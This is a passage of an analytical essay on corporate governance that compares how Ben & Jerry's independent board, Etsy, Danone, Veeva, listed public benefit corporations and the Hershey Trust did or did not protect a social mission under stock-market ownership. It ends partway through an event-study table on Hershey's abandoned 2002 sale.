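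These powers overlapped in ordinary decisions. A license to sell ice cream abroad is an operational matter because it is a commercial contract, but it also lets another company use the trademark, so the board could object. Public statements were harder because the board's veto over marketing material could block a statement but couldn't get one published. If the directors wanted to publish a statement and the chief executive refused, the people who ran the website worked for the chief executive.

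The merger agreement entitled Ben & Jerry's to a court injunction if Unilever broke its promises. It was much less clear who could decide to sue in the company's name.

### Two decades of private disagreement

For about twenty years, the directors and Unilever kept their conflicts private. Ben & Jerry's released flavors honoring Barack Obama's presidency and supporting action on climate change, and Unilever continued to fund the Foundation.

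The directors also won some arguments about operations. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing the factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The board believed this would devastate the local economy and objected that it would violate the social mission, and Unilever kept the factory open. This is the board's account, from a complaint it filed in 2022. Ben & Jerry's Foundation adds that the directors resisted cheaper ingredients and adopted standards that excluded genetically modified ones. Tension was frequent, and the directors sometimes considered suing.

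The factory in Waterbury, Vermont, is the best example in this history of guardians winning an argument with an owner over money. Unilever was a listed company, and its shareholders didn't stop it from giving way. Most of them probably never heard about it. By 2021 Unilever was worth about $150 billion, so one factory made little difference to its profits, and keeping it open offended nobody outside the company.

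### The decision on sales in Israeli-held territory

An Israeli businessman, Avi Zinger, had made and sold Ben & Jerry's under license since the late 1980s, both in Israel and in territory Israel held beyond its 1967 borders. From about 2014 activists pressed the board to end sales in that territory. Anuradha Mittal, who also ran the Oakland Institute, a nonprofit, became the board's chair in 2018. In July 2020 the board passed a resolution in which it told managers to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements.

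That October an amendment removed the territory from Zinger's license, but he kept selling there. Fried and Reiter think he had little choice, because Israeli law forbids businesses from discriminating between customers by location. They conclude that Ben & Jerry's could leave the settlements only by leaving Israel altogether.

On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would let the license expire at the end of 2022. The chief executive had insisted, against the board's wishes, that the announcement also say the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The two sides were now fighting over who spoke for the company, and the board sent NBC its own statement accusing Unilever and the chief executive of violating the acquisition agreement.

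Fried and Reiter argue that the directors exceeded their mandate. None of the eleven priorities concerned foreign policy. Ben & Jerry's had sold ice cream in Israel for decades, and in 2000 it had promised to help Unilever do business there. The company's articles also call its mission "nonpartisan", which is hard to reconcile with taking a side in this conflict.

The directors say that political activism was part of the mission Unilever promised to preserve, because Ben & Jerry's was campaigning on Cold War spending and the Gulf War before Unilever bought it. They also say that they had restricted licenses on human rights grounds before, and that Unilever at first supported the 2021 decision.

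The directors' case looks stronger under the licensing clause than under the list of priorities. The clause applied if a majority reasonably thought a use of the trademark would harm the brand's integrity. For a brand known for its politics, where it does business could plausibly matter. But the clause gave the directors a veto over the chief executive, and it was less clear that they could stop Unilever itself from selling the Israeli business. No court has decided the question, because the parties settled the lawsuit that raised it.

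Neither account comes from a neutral observer. Fried was an expert witness in a related arbitration, and the paper takes parts of its chronology from Unilever's court filings. The directors' account comes from their own lawyers.

### What the dispute cost Unilever's shareholders

Fried and Reiter write that Unilever's shares lost almost $10 billion in value around this time. That figure is about right, since the shares fell by as much as 6%, but the cause is much less certain. Unilever released disappointing results three days after the Israel announcement. According to the headline of the article that Fried and Reiter cite for the fall, the cause was rising commodity prices, which had hurt the outlook for profit margins. They mention the weak results but don't estimate how much of the loss was due to them and how much to the Israel announcement.

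They also note that Unilever lost far more market value than Ben & Jerry's was worth. They offer this as a measure of the damage, but it is also a reason to doubt that the dispute caused most of the loss. Even if investors had decided that Ben & Jerry's was worthless, this would explain only a small part of the $10 billion. They would also have had to expect serious harm to Dove, Hellmann's and Unilever's other brands. Higher commodity prices affect many of those brands at once, so they can explain a 6% fall far more easily.

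Daily share prices would help to show what caused the fall. The Israel decision is the likelier cause if the shares fell more than those of similar companies on 19, 20 and 21 July, and the results are likelier if most of the fall came on 22 July. Without that comparison, the evidence doesn't support treating the $10 billion as the cost of having an independent board.

More than 30 US states had laws against investing in or doing business with companies that boycott Israel, and at least six ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. New York's main state fund held $111 million of Unilever stock, less than 0.1% of the company. Selling it took no cash from Unilever, because other investors bought the shares. The divestments were embarrassing and may have lowered the share price slightly, but they can't account for billions of dollars.

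Nelson Peltz was a more serious problem for the directors. His activist fund, Trian, was already building a stake in Unilever when he met the chief executive, Alan Jope, in late 2021 and advised him to end the boycott. Peltz joined Unilever's board in July 2022, and two months later Jope announced his retirement. Fried and Reiter count Jope's departure among the events of the battle, but the Reuters headline they cite mentions a "GSK debacle", a reference to Unilever's failed bid for the drugmaker's consumer health business.

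Shareholders also sued Unilever for not telling them about the board's July 2020 resolution during the year before the company acted on it. A federal judge dismissed the case. According to Legal Newsline, she found that the executives' knowledge of the resolution did not show they knew their public statements were inaccurate, because the company was not certain to carry it out. Whenever a listed company's guardian makes a decision in private, executives may have to judge when it is firm enough that investors need to hear about it.

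### The transfer and two lawsuits

In June 2022, six months before Zinger's license was due to expire, Unilever settled a lawsuit he had brought by transferring the Israeli business to him. He received rights to the brand's Hebrew and Arabic trademarks, but not the English ones, and can keep selling in Israel and the territory beyond its 1967 borders indefinitely. The directors had tried to end his license, and the transfer is the main evidence for Fried and Reiter's claim that they achieved the opposite of their aim.

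The directors sued Unilever in July, after the transfer had closed, and settled in December. They did not get the Israeli business back, but Unilever promised to respect the board's authority and to pay $5 million to humanitarian and human rights groups chosen by Mittal, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. In a 2023 amendment, it promised another $2 million a year, for at least ten years, to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers or otherwise benefit them. Fried and Reiter see these payments as a further cost to investors. For directors who cared about Palestinian rights, they were also a partial success, so the mission failed less completely than "the opposite" suggests.

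The settlement soon led to new disputes. Unilever refused to fund two organizations that Mittal had chosen, and in March 2024 an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. Mittal chose two more, and Unilever refused again. In November the directors filed a second lawsuit, accusing Unilever of blocking those donations, failing to pay for the almonds and suppressing four statements about Gaza. In an amended complaint, Ben & Jerry's (2025) accused Unilever of threatening staff over public statements that Unilever wanted to censor. Unilever denied the claims. Earlier in 2024, Unilever's chief executive at the time, Hein Schumacher, sounded relaxed about the board, saying that "sometimes they give their views", according to Fortune (2024).

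As the case went on, the directors added complaints that Unilever had barred a post for Donald Trump's 2025 inauguration because it mentioned him by name. They also say Unilever forced out Dave Stever, the chief executive of Ben & Jerry's, for cooperating with them, but Unilever says he resigned voluntarily. In June 2025 Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, saying its trustees were resisting basic oversight. The Foundation replies that an audit, the first Unilever had demanded in 24 years, found no wrongdoing.

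By February 2025, Unilever was preparing to separate its ice cream business and list it on the stock market. The brief alleges that Jostein Solheim, a senior Unilever executive, told Stever that month that "the board's behavior will make that more difficult", and warned him that his job was at risk if the directors didn't "get in line". Solheim had once run Ben & Jerry's and had called its social mission "integral to how we do business".

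### The spin-off and the term limits

Unilever completed the separation on 6 December 2025. The Magnum Ice Cream Company, which now owns Ben & Jerry's along with brands such as Breyers and Wall's, is listed in Amsterdam, London and New York. Unilever kept a 19.9% stake (Reuters, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*, 2026). Unilever had presented the spin-off as part of a wider growth plan. Fried and Reiter suspect that it also wanted to escape the independent directors, which is plausible, though it may have had other reasons.

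Magnum warned investors before the listing that the governance of Ben & Jerry's might pose risks to its reputation and operations. It also told them, according to Ben & Jerry's Foundation, that this governance "will not change as a result of the Demerger". Within ten days of the separation, Magnum had amended the bylaws to limit Class I directors to nine years, including years already served. This disqualified Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors were required to sign Magnum's code of conduct and resigned instead, leaving only the two company appointees on the board.

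The directors argue that Magnum broke the 2000 agreement, which forbids the owner to remove a Class I director unless a majority of the Class I directors ask for it. They say that making sitting directors ineligible amounts to removing them. Magnum, quoted in VermontBiz's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum*, says the changes were "wholly aligned with the merger agreement" and brought Ben & Jerry's into line with standard corporate governance. BakeryAndSnacks' *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026) reports that the directors call the episode a purge, while Unilever calls it a lawful application of governance rules.

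A nine-year limit is unremarkable, but applying it retroactively is harder to defend as routine. Magnum did so during a lawsuit, and the change immediately disqualified the chair who was leading the other side. The timing is good reason for suspicion, but it doesn't settle whether the contract allows the change.

A few months before the removals, Van den Hoek judged that the independent directors' control of the board had proved "surprisingly resilient", far more so than Unilever's contractual promises. Magnum then got around that control by changing who was eligible to serve. If its method is lawful, the directors were never as secure as they seemed, and Fried and Reiter are wrong to call them "fully insulated". Fried and Reiter reply in a footnote that everyone treated the directors as unaccountable for more than four years, during which they did considerable damage. That fairly describes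 those years, but it also means that investors' ability to remove a company's guardians may depend on who is allowed to rewrite its bylaws.

### The lawsuit after August 2026

On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims in the directors' second lawsuit and part of an eighth, and made Magnum the main defendant in place of Unilever. The two claims that survived in full concern missed payments under the settlement, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). The directors may also challenge the new eligibility rules, so the dispute over the term limits continues.

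Castel ruled that the agreement gave neither the Class I directors nor the Foundation a right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's, without deciding whether Unilever had censored anyone. He acknowledged that the clauses giving the board authority were "in tension" with those limiting its power to sue (Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*). But the agreement gave a complete list of the board's powers, and it did not include suing for the company.

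This severely weakened the board's ability to protect the mission. The directors had "primary responsibility" for it, but if the owner ignored them, most of the legal claims that might have stopped the owner belonged to a company whose chief executive the owner appoints. The directors could still bring some claims themselves, such as the one over the payments. In Daily Journal's *When 'mission protection' meets M&A reality* (2026), corporate lawyers asked whether the structure was ever built to last.

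Ten days after the ruling, Mirza (2026) reported in *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission* that the company had three new independent directors, with experience in areas such as civil rights and free speech. The former directors say Magnum intends to choose all the independent directors from now on. If it does, the owner will be choosing the directors who are supposed to check it, although they may still have opinions about the mission.

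In counterclaims filed on 4 September, Magnum accuses Mittal of breaching her fiduciary duties, creating a toxic culture and channeling about $350,000 from the Foundation to the Oakland Institute. Her lawyer calls the counterclaims an attempt to intimidate her over her advocacy for Palestinian rights, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). She is suing Unilever and Magnum for defamation in San Francisco, and both companies have asked the court to dismiss that case.

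The Foundation's funding is also in dispute. In July, the Foundation said its operations were at risk unless Magnum restored its funding, while Magnum said it was "firmly committed" to providing the money (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*).

Greenfield resigned in protest in September 2025. Cohen is still campaigning, and has accused Magnum of "destroying" the brand's future by stopping it from criticizing Trump. Magnum replies that Ben & Jerry's remains a "bold voice for social justice" (The Straits Times, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's co-founder says brand being 'destroyed' by Magnum*). For Cohen, the question is whether the company will keep taking "stands that not everybody agrees with" (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). The founders now want to separate the brand from Magnum,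 whose quarterly revenue rose by more than 12% despite the dispute (Neerman, 2026, *Long summer boosts sales at Magnum*).

### A listed parent in the quiet years too

Unilever was a listed company both in 2008, when it kept the Waterbury factory open, and in 2022, when it transferred the Israeli business over the directors' objections. Its listing therefore cannot by itself explain why its peace with the board ended in 2021. The more obvious changes were a chair who cared deeply about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and a decision that angered governments and customers far beyond Vermont.

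The facts fit the view that listings wear down missions, with shareholders starting to push only once a mission becomes expensive. They also fit a simpler explanation, that any owner pushes back when a subsidiary causes this much trouble. A private owner would also have faced Zinger's lawsuit, the Israeli proceedings and the customers who stopped buying, but not Peltz's purchase of shares, the pension funds' sales or the class action by shareholders. The conflict would have been serious without the listing. Of the three pressures the listing added, only Peltz's arrival seems likely to have changed Unilever's behavior much.

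Magnum's stock market debut is the more suggestive episode, because the bylaw changes came within days of it and Solheim had allegedly warned ten months earlier that the board's conduct would make a listing harder. But Ben & Jerry's Foundation also alleges that in February 2024, a month before Unilever announced the spin-off, Peter ter Kulve told Stever to fix his board or "I will get rid of them". Ter Kulve was then head of ice cream at Unilever and is now Magnum's chief executive. If both allegations are true, the listing may have affected the timing of the bylaw changes, but the wish to remove the directors came before it.

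The move to Magnum also took Ben & Jerry's from one listed owner to another, so it doesn't show what happens when a private company first sells shares to the public. Ben & Jerry's did that in 1984, when its founders still held control and it had no guardian of its mission.

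## Etsy, Danone and Veeva: a social purpose with no controlling guardian

Etsy, Danone and Veeva Systems were listed companies that made a social purpose part of their identity or their charter. Their shareholders could choose the whole board, whereas most of Ben & Jerry's directors did not owe their seats to its owner. If the purpose became expensive, the only people in a position to defend it were people the shareholders could replace.

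### A label and a legal form

Etsy was a certified B Corp, and Veeva is a public benefit corporation (PBC). A B Corp is a company that B Lab, a private nonprofit, has certified as meeting its social and environmental standards. PBC status is a legal form that carries the balancing duty. A company can be either, both or neither. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that advised Veeva on becoming a PBC, tells clients that the two decisions are independent.

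B Lab's certificate is evidence of how a company has behaved up to the assessment, but it doesn't bind the directors afterwards. Climateer Investing's *Etsy Drops 7.77% On News It's Still Etsy (ETSY)* (2017) quotes the finance columnist Matt Levine, who wrote that being a B Corp "has no real legal effect" and that Etsy's charter and bylaws were standard for a listed company.

Under B Lab's rules, however, a listed company eventually had to become a benefit corporation in law to keep its certification. Etsy faced this requirement in 2017, during a fight with investors.

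### Etsy's certificate

Etsy runs an online marketplace for handmade goods. It was already a B Corp when it listed in April 2015, and supporters of mission-driven business hoped its success would bring investors to similar companies, according to Quartz. The shares soon fell well below their early peak. Technical.ly (2017) reported that revenue growth slowed from 44% at the beginning of 2015 to 25% at the end of 2016.

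On 2 May 2017 Etsy announced a quarterly loss of $421,000, against a profit of $1.2 million a year earlier. It also said that Josh Silverman, a director, would replace Chad Dickerson as chief executive. Earlier that day a shareholder, Black-and-White Capital, had called on Etsy to explore a sale and to separate the roles of chairman and chief executive, according to Fortune's *E-commerce Site Etsy Names New CEO as Shares Plummet 14%* (2017). The same month, two other investors, TPG and Dragoneer, disclosed stakes of 4.3% and 3.7% and urged the company to consider its strategic alternatives, which usually means a sale. Etsy responded in June by promising to contain costs and focus on growth. It cut 230 jobs that year, 22% of its workforce, according to Market Realist's *Etsy in 2017* (2018).

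Investors' influence is clearest in the job cuts. Their role in Dickerson's departure is harder to judge. Finding a new chief executive takes time, so the directors must have been working on the change before Black-and-White made its criticism public. Shareholders may have pressed them privately, or the slowing growth may have been reason enough.

In late November Silverman announced that Etsy would give up its B Corp status. To keep it, the company would have had to become a benefit corporation by December, a process he called "complicated, and untested" for companies already listed (EcommerceBytes, *Etsy Gives Up B Corp Status to Maintain Corporate Structure*).

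He was right that it was untested, since no listed company converted until Veeva did, more than three years later. Converting was also much harder in 2017 than it is now. *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (Dammann, 2024) traces how Delaware lowered the approval needed to become a PBC from 90% of outstanding shares to two-thirds in August 2015, and to a simple majority in 2020. Because the threshold applied to all outstanding shares, not voting had the same effect as voting no. If 80% of Etsy's shares had been voted in 2017, more than 83% of those votes would have had to be yes. TPG and Dragoneer alone held 8% of the company.

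The timing suggests that the activists were not the main reason Etsy gave up its certification. Technical.ly had pointed out the tension between the certification and Etsy's duties to shareholders before the 2015 listing. By 19 May 2017, about two weeks into Silverman's tenure, it had relayed a report that Etsy would probably let the certification lapse. Silverman said in November that Etsy had been saying so publicly "over the past year", which may reach back to before the campaign. Privately held companies have also given up certification over B Lab's legal requirement. Disconnect, which makes privacy software, wrote in *We're no longer a Certified B Corporation* that it could not spare the time and resources to change its legal documents.

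Without B Lab's rule, Etsy could probably have kept its certification even under pressure from activists, because certification alone did not change its directors' duties. Without the activists, Etsy would still have faced the December deadline, but its board might have been more willing to ask shareholders for a difficult vote. B Lab's rule therefore forced the decision, and shareholder pressure made seeking a vote less attractive, though how much less is guesswork because Etsy never held one.

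Losing the certificate is also weak evidence that Etsy lost its mission. A better measure would be what the company stopped doing for its sellers, its staff or the environment because it cost too much. In its report on 2017, Etsy still set out social goals, and Silverman described its business model and its impact strategy as "mutually reinforcing". That may well be true of a marketplace that earns more when its sellers do, but it gives no guidance for when the two conflict, which is when a mission is needed.

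### Danone's chief executive

Danone, the French food group behind Evian and Actimel, went further than Etsy by writing its purpose into its articles of association. In June 2020, more than 99% of voting shareholders approved its becoming an *entreprise à mission*, or mission company, a status French law had recently created. The articles would also include social and environmental objectives, and an independent Mission Committee would oversee progress toward them, according to WBCSD's *Shareholders unanimously vote for Danone* (2020). Danone was the first listed company to do this. Emmanuel Faber, its chairman and chief executive, told shareholders that they had "toppled the statue of Milton Friedman", the economist best known for arguing that a company's social responsibility is to increase its profits.

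Faber lost his jobs as chairman and chief executive within nine months. Bluebell Capital Partners, an activist fund in London, bought shares at the end of 2020 and asked Danone to split the two roles and replace him, according to FoodBev Media's *Danone to focus on value after Bluebell demands CEO replacement* (2021). Another investor, Artisan Partners, also called for a new chief executive. In early March, Faber agreed to step down as chief executive but stay on as chairman, and promised to stick to his strategy. Less than two weeks later, the board removed him from both positions. Afanasieva, in *Danone CEO exit gives France governance upgrade*, points out that the funds didn't need a shareholder vote.

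Bluebell and Artisan together owned less than 6% of Danone, too little to win a shareholder vote on their own. The directors must therefore have found their case persuasive, or expected that other shareholders would.

Danone's mission may not have been the reason for Faber's removal. The Conversation quotes the funds' complaint about "poor operational record and questionable capital allocation choices", which could be made against any underperforming chief executive. Danone's sales had slowed during the pandemic, particularly in China, and its share price had lagged. FoodNavigator's *Danone jettisons Faber as Chairman and CEO* (2021) observed that his critics had not directly attacked his approach of serving several groups besides shareholders.

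They came close, though. Bluebell also said that Danone under Faber had failed to strike the right balance between shareholder value and sustainability. According to ImpactAlpha, Artisan had been among the tiny minority who opposed the mission status in 2020, and one of Artisan's own investors later criticized the firm for the campaign against Faber. Faber would very likely have kept his job if the share price had been rising, and he might have lost it just as quickly with the same results and no mission. At most, the evidence supports the conclusion that the mission won Faber no extra patience and gave his opponents another argument against him.

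Danone kept its mission-company status after Faber left. Its articles still contained the purpose, and its account of the next shareholder meeting, Danone (2021), referred to its adoption of that model. Four days after his removal, the researchers Jérémy Lévêque and Blanche Segrestin argued in *Le Monde* that the case did not yet show that the status had failed (the University of Montpellier reproduces the article in translation). They wrote that Faber's departure didn't rule out continued work toward the company's social and environmental aims.

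That is a fair reading of the status's purpose. It committed Danone to objectives and had a committee monitor them, but the committee had no power over who ran the company. However, someone still has to decide each year how much to spend on the objectives. Under Faber, Danone invested in regenerative agriculture and in reducing plastics, and it reported earnings adjusted for its carbon emissions. A successor could cut the budget for all of this without changing the articles, so any cut would have to be looked for in Danone's spending.

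### Veeva's vote

Veeva sells cloud software to drug companies, and unlike Etsy and Danone it was doing very well when it took on a legal purpose. Its share price had risen 14-fold since its 2013 IPO. Shareholders approved its conversion to a PBC in January 2021, and it took effect on 1 February. Veeva (2021) reported that 99% of voting shareholders had supported the proposal, including the vast majority of its largest holders.

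According to the law firm Cooley (2021), Veeva had about 136 million Class A shares with one vote each and 15 million Class B shares with ten votes each. The Class B holders therefore had 150 million votes, or 52% of the total, which was enough for a simple majority on their own. But ordinary shareholders also supported the conversion overwhelmingly. If everyone voted and every vote against came from Class A, the opponents held only about 2% of that class.

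This is weaker evidence than it looks that stock market investors will accept a social purpose, because Veeva told them the purpose would cost them nothing. "Nothing will change from an operations perspective," a Veeva executive named Shawah said in Outsourcing-Pharma's *Veeva Systems converts to a public benefit corporation* (2021). Josh Faddis, the general counsel, told ImpactAlpha that the company didn't see the change as a trade-off with financial performance. Executives also had a commercial reason for the change, because they thought PBC status would help drug companies trust Veeva with their clinical trials and other sensitive data.

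Faddis said that Veeva's management had also prepared by meeting its 20 largest investors and the proxy advisers, firms that advise institutions on how to vote. Some investors were enthusiastic, and he described the reaction among those most interested in social questions as "almost pent-up demand" (National Law Review's *Public Benefit Corporations are Going Public*).

When management opposed the idea, shareholders did too. In 2021 shareholders at 15 other companies proposed converting to a PBC, and all 15 companies recommended a vote against. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, most of the proposals won between 1% and 3%, and the best result, at Yelp, was just under 12%. Differences between the companies and the proposals must explain some of that gap, but investors who wanted PBC status for its own sake would not have given it 99% at one company and 2% at another. Most investors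 seem to have followed the board, so a large vote for a mission is weak evidence of how shareholders would act if the board changed its mind.

Veeva's status would make a visible difference only in a decision that an ordinary board could not have justified to its shareholders. One example would be selling the company to the lower of two bidders because the higher bidder would neglect patients. Turning away a customer to protect patients' data would not qualify, since any software company could defend that as good for its reputation. Veeva's executives gave investors no reason to expect such a decision. They presented the conversion as a legal description of how they already ran the company, so even if they were entirely sincere, Veeva might go for years without making a decision that outsiders could attribute to its status.

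### The listed PBCs as a group

Dammann, a law professor at the University of Texas, has made the fullest study of listed PBCs. He found 19 that had traded by the end of 2023, excluding one shell company that had no business yet. The earliest, Laureate Education, listed in February 2017. He had enough financial data on 17 of them to match each with 20 ordinary Delaware corporations by size and years on the market, giving 340 comparison companies. He read all the charters by hand, looking for provisions that would make the public benefit harder to abandon.

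Few companies had added much:

- Four of the 19 charters required more than a simple majority to drop PBC status or change the stated benefit. Of the other 15, 13 used such supermajorities to protect different parts of the charter.
- Nine had share classes with unequal votes, which protect the mission for as long as the founders who hold the extra votes believe in it.
- Eleven had at least one of these two protections.
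- None made it easier for shareholders to sue over the public benefit.

The 13 charters are the strongest evidence, because their drafters wrote a supermajority clause but did not apply it to the mission. On other measures, the PBCs were almost indistinguishable from the ordinary companies. The average PBC had 5.06 of six provisions that protect a board against its shareholders, and the average ordinary company had 5.00. Their directors had similar backgrounds, and their ratings for environmental and social performance were about the same. PBCs paid lower dividends and had less debt, which Dammann thinks is consistent with a weaker focus on shareholders' wealth. But with 17 companies, most of them new to the market, these differences could have many other causes.

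He offers a more charitable explanation for the weak charters. Most of the law firms that handled these listings had never taken a PBC public, and the more experienced firms wrote stronger protections. On that view, some founders may have wanted a durable mission but had lawyers who didn't know how to protect it.

The study does not test share prices, and no other study appears to do so for listed PBCs. One obstacle is that an event study compares a company's share price before and after an announcement, and only three of the 19 companies were already trading when they became PBCs. The closest study is *Stock market response to the statement on the purpose of a corporation* (Glambosky and Jory, 2023), which examines 163 listed companies whose chief executives signed a 2019 pledge by the Business Roundtable, an American business lobby, to deliver value to customers, workers and communities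 as well as shareholders. Share prices rose around the announcement. But the pledge was not binding, so the result shows only that investors don't mind talk of a wider purpose, not what they would pay for a company whose directors might act on it.

Private investors have been easier to study. Chen and Mezzanotti (2026), in *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy*, collected data on all of the more than 6,000 PBCs registered in Delaware through 2024. Within three years of founding, 11.2% of PBC start-ups had raised venture capital, twice the 5.6% rate for ordinary Delaware start-ups. This seems to be partly because some funds want social impact as well as returns. Investment in PBCs rose when venture firms raised funds with a social aim, and fell where states stopped public pension funds from considering such aims. This fits the idea that PBC status helps founders find investors who share their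 goals. Once a company lists, it can no longer choose who buys its shares.

Dammann read each charter as it stood in the company's first year as a listed PBC, so we can't tell from his figures how many companies later dropped PBC status. He records three that had ended their SEC registration by the end of 2023, but a company can leave the stock market and remain a PBC.

The shoe company Allbirds shows how easily a listed PBC can abandon its purpose. It listed in 2021 as a PBC committed to environmental conservation. In March 2026 it agreed to sell its shoe business for $39 million, about 1% of its peak market value. Two weeks later it announced that it would rent out computing power for AI under the name NewBird AI, and asked shareholders to remove references to its environmental purpose, according to Fortune (2026). They approved the charter amendment in June by 26,898,660 votes to 28,038,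 or 99.9% of the votes cast for or against (Allbirds, *Form 8-K*, 2026). Veeva's management won a slightly smaller share for a change in the opposite direction.

Allbirds had almost no business left by then, so its case doesn't show that shareholders force healthy companies to give up their missions. Its shareholders were mostly choosing between an unlikely new venture and nothing. But once management wanted to drop the environmental purpose, nobody was left to defend it.

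### One ruling and a long silence

In the spring of 2026, Fried and Reiter found no Delaware case law on the balancing duty. The first ruling came on 29 July, in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (2026). It concerned a private company, MPower Financing, so there was still no ruling on the duty involving a listed PBC.

MPower needed money and turned to two of its investors, one of which had two people on the board. A committee of independent directors negotiated the deal. The investors received debt that they could convert into shares, and converting it would raise their combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other current and former shareholders sued, claiming that the committee had breached its duties, mainly by not properly checking whether anyone else would offer better terms. The court dismissed the case.

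In an ordinary Delaware corporation, directors who sell control must seek the best price reasonably available, a rule lawyers call *Revlon* after a 1986 case. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) reports that PBC directors have no such duty and must balance shareholders' money against the other two interests even when they sell control. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, by Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, adds that the court applied the statute's protection for informed and disinterested directors, and read that protection's last condition as ruling out only decisions so bad that they waste the company's assets. The plaintiffs had complained about the price but had not challenged how the committee balanced all three interests, so they had not shown that its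 decision was uninformed or conflicted.

This makes a PBC's board safer when it refuses a rich but unsuitable buyer, but it doesn't help someone who thinks a board has neglected the mission. The first time the balancing duty mattered in court, it protected directors from shareholders who wanted a better deal.

No court has ruled against a listed PBC for neglecting its mission, but this is poor evidence that such companies have kept to their missions, because the statute makes these suits hard to bring and win. As Dammann points out, neglecting a public benefit often costs shareholders nothing, so there may be no damages to collect even if they win. Every PBC charter in his comparison also limited directors' personal liability, so there would be few lawsuits even if boards were neglecting their missions. Most listed PBCs are also only a few years old, and disputes settled privately produce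 no ruling.

The lack of court rulings is a little more informative about shareholders who think a PBC has given up too much profit, because they have real losses to sue over and lawyers willing to take their cases. No court had ruled on such a claim against a listed PBC, which suggests that few of these companies had sacrificed enough money to provoke one. It might also mean that investors had cheaper remedies than suing. At Danone, the funds that wanted Faber out held less than 6% of the shares, and the board removed him about two months after Bluebell's campaign became public.

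## Hershey and Novo Nordisk: listed companies controlled by foundations

Two investment funds with less than 6% of Danone's shares helped force out its chief executive. No fund could force such a change at Hershey, the American chocolate maker, or at Novo Nordisk, the Danish drugmaker behind Ozempic and Wegovy. A charitable trust holds most of the votes in Hershey, and a foundation holds most of the votes in Novo Nordisk, so investors cannot gain control of either company by buying its shares on the stock market.

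Both charities are about a century old, so they are good evidence that a body with a charitable purpose can keep control of a listed company for decades. They are weaker evidence that a listed company can keep pursuing a mission that reduces its profits, because both charities depend largely on their company's profits for their income.

### A school that lives on chocolate

Milton Hershey and his wife Catherine had no children, and in 1909 they founded a boarding school for orphan boys in Hershey, Pennsylvania, the town he had built around his factory. In 1918 he gave the school's trust almost everything he owned, including shares in his chocolate company worth $60 million. The school now also admits girls and poor children who are not orphans. It had about 1,700 pupils when *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008) examined how the trustees had used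 their power.

That power comes from Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, against one for the common stock that the public buys. The trust holds nearly all the Class B shares. Overall, it has about 28% of Hershey's shares and 79% of the votes, based on share counts in the company's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026) and its latest proxy statement, the document that a company sends shareholders before a vote. Three of Hershey's eleven directors, including the chair, are also directors of the company that acts as trustee.

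Hershey's board believes this structure gives the company "a distinct competitive advantage" because the trust takes a long-term view. Recent returns are inconclusive. Between December 2022 and December 2025, Hershey's shareholders lost 15.1%, while those of the median company in its peer group lost 28.8% and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, gained 82.5%.

The long view has also made Hershey's managers timid. Once they knew that the school depended on the company's dividends, they grew wary of new methods. Demand for chocolate boomed after the Second World War, but Milton Hershey's successor rationed the company's products and built silos for a huge reserve of cocoa beans, because he feared that a swing in cocoa prices might hurt the school. Klick and Sitkoff think this caution is partly why Hershey never matched the international reach of Mars or Nestlé. An investor with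 shares in fifty companies would have wanted Hershey to take the risk, but the trust wanted steady profits.

### The sale that Pennsylvania stopped

By 2002 Hershey stock made up 57% of the trust's $5.8 billion, and the trustees decided this was too much to hold in one company. The office of Pennsylvania's attorney general had urged them to diversify in December 2001. On 25 July 2002 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the trustees planned to sell their controlling stake.

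The town's residents feared for their jobs and put up signs reading "Don't Shut Down Chocolate Town". The attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, asked a court to stop the sale. He had standing because the law gives the state the job of suing a charity's trustees, as a charity has no owners to do it. Fisher argued that the public was the ultimate beneficiary of every charitable trust. The trustees replied that the founding deed named only the school as beneficiary.

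A judge blocked the sale on 4 September. He thought a buyer would probably cut jobs to earn back the purchase price, and he noted that the trust's income already exceeded the school's expenses. Bids still came in, including one from the chewing gum company Wrigley, which offered $12.5 billion, or about $89 a share, and promised to keep the local factories open. On 17 September, after ten hours of argument, the trustees voted ten to seven to reject every bid. Their chairman had received death threats and had an armed guard at his home. In November Fisher announced that ten trustees would step down, including all seven who had voted to continue with the sale.

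Pennsylvania then changed its law. Trustees of a charity must now consider how their investment decisions would affect the local economy. Before selling a controlling stake that the founder left them, they must notify the attorney general and the company's employees in the state. If the attorney general objects, the trustees must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that the sale is necessary.

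### Pricing the abandoned sale

Klick and Sitkoff used an event study to estimate what the abandoned sale cost. They first measured how Hershey's shares had moved with the S&P 500 over the 100 trading days before the news broke, which gave them an equation:

expected return = λ + φ × market return

Here λ is the return that Hershey's shares would make on a day when the market didn't move, and φ is how strongly they respond to the market. The "abnormal" return is the actual return minus the expected one, which is the part not attributable to the market's movements.

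| Date in 2002 | News | Closing price, before and after | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 July | The plan to sell becomes public | $62.50 to $78.30 | +25.5% |
| 4 September | A judge blocks the sale | $75.60 to $72.51 | −4.7% |
| 18 September | Investors learn that the trustees have given up | $73.81 to $65.00 | nearly −12% |

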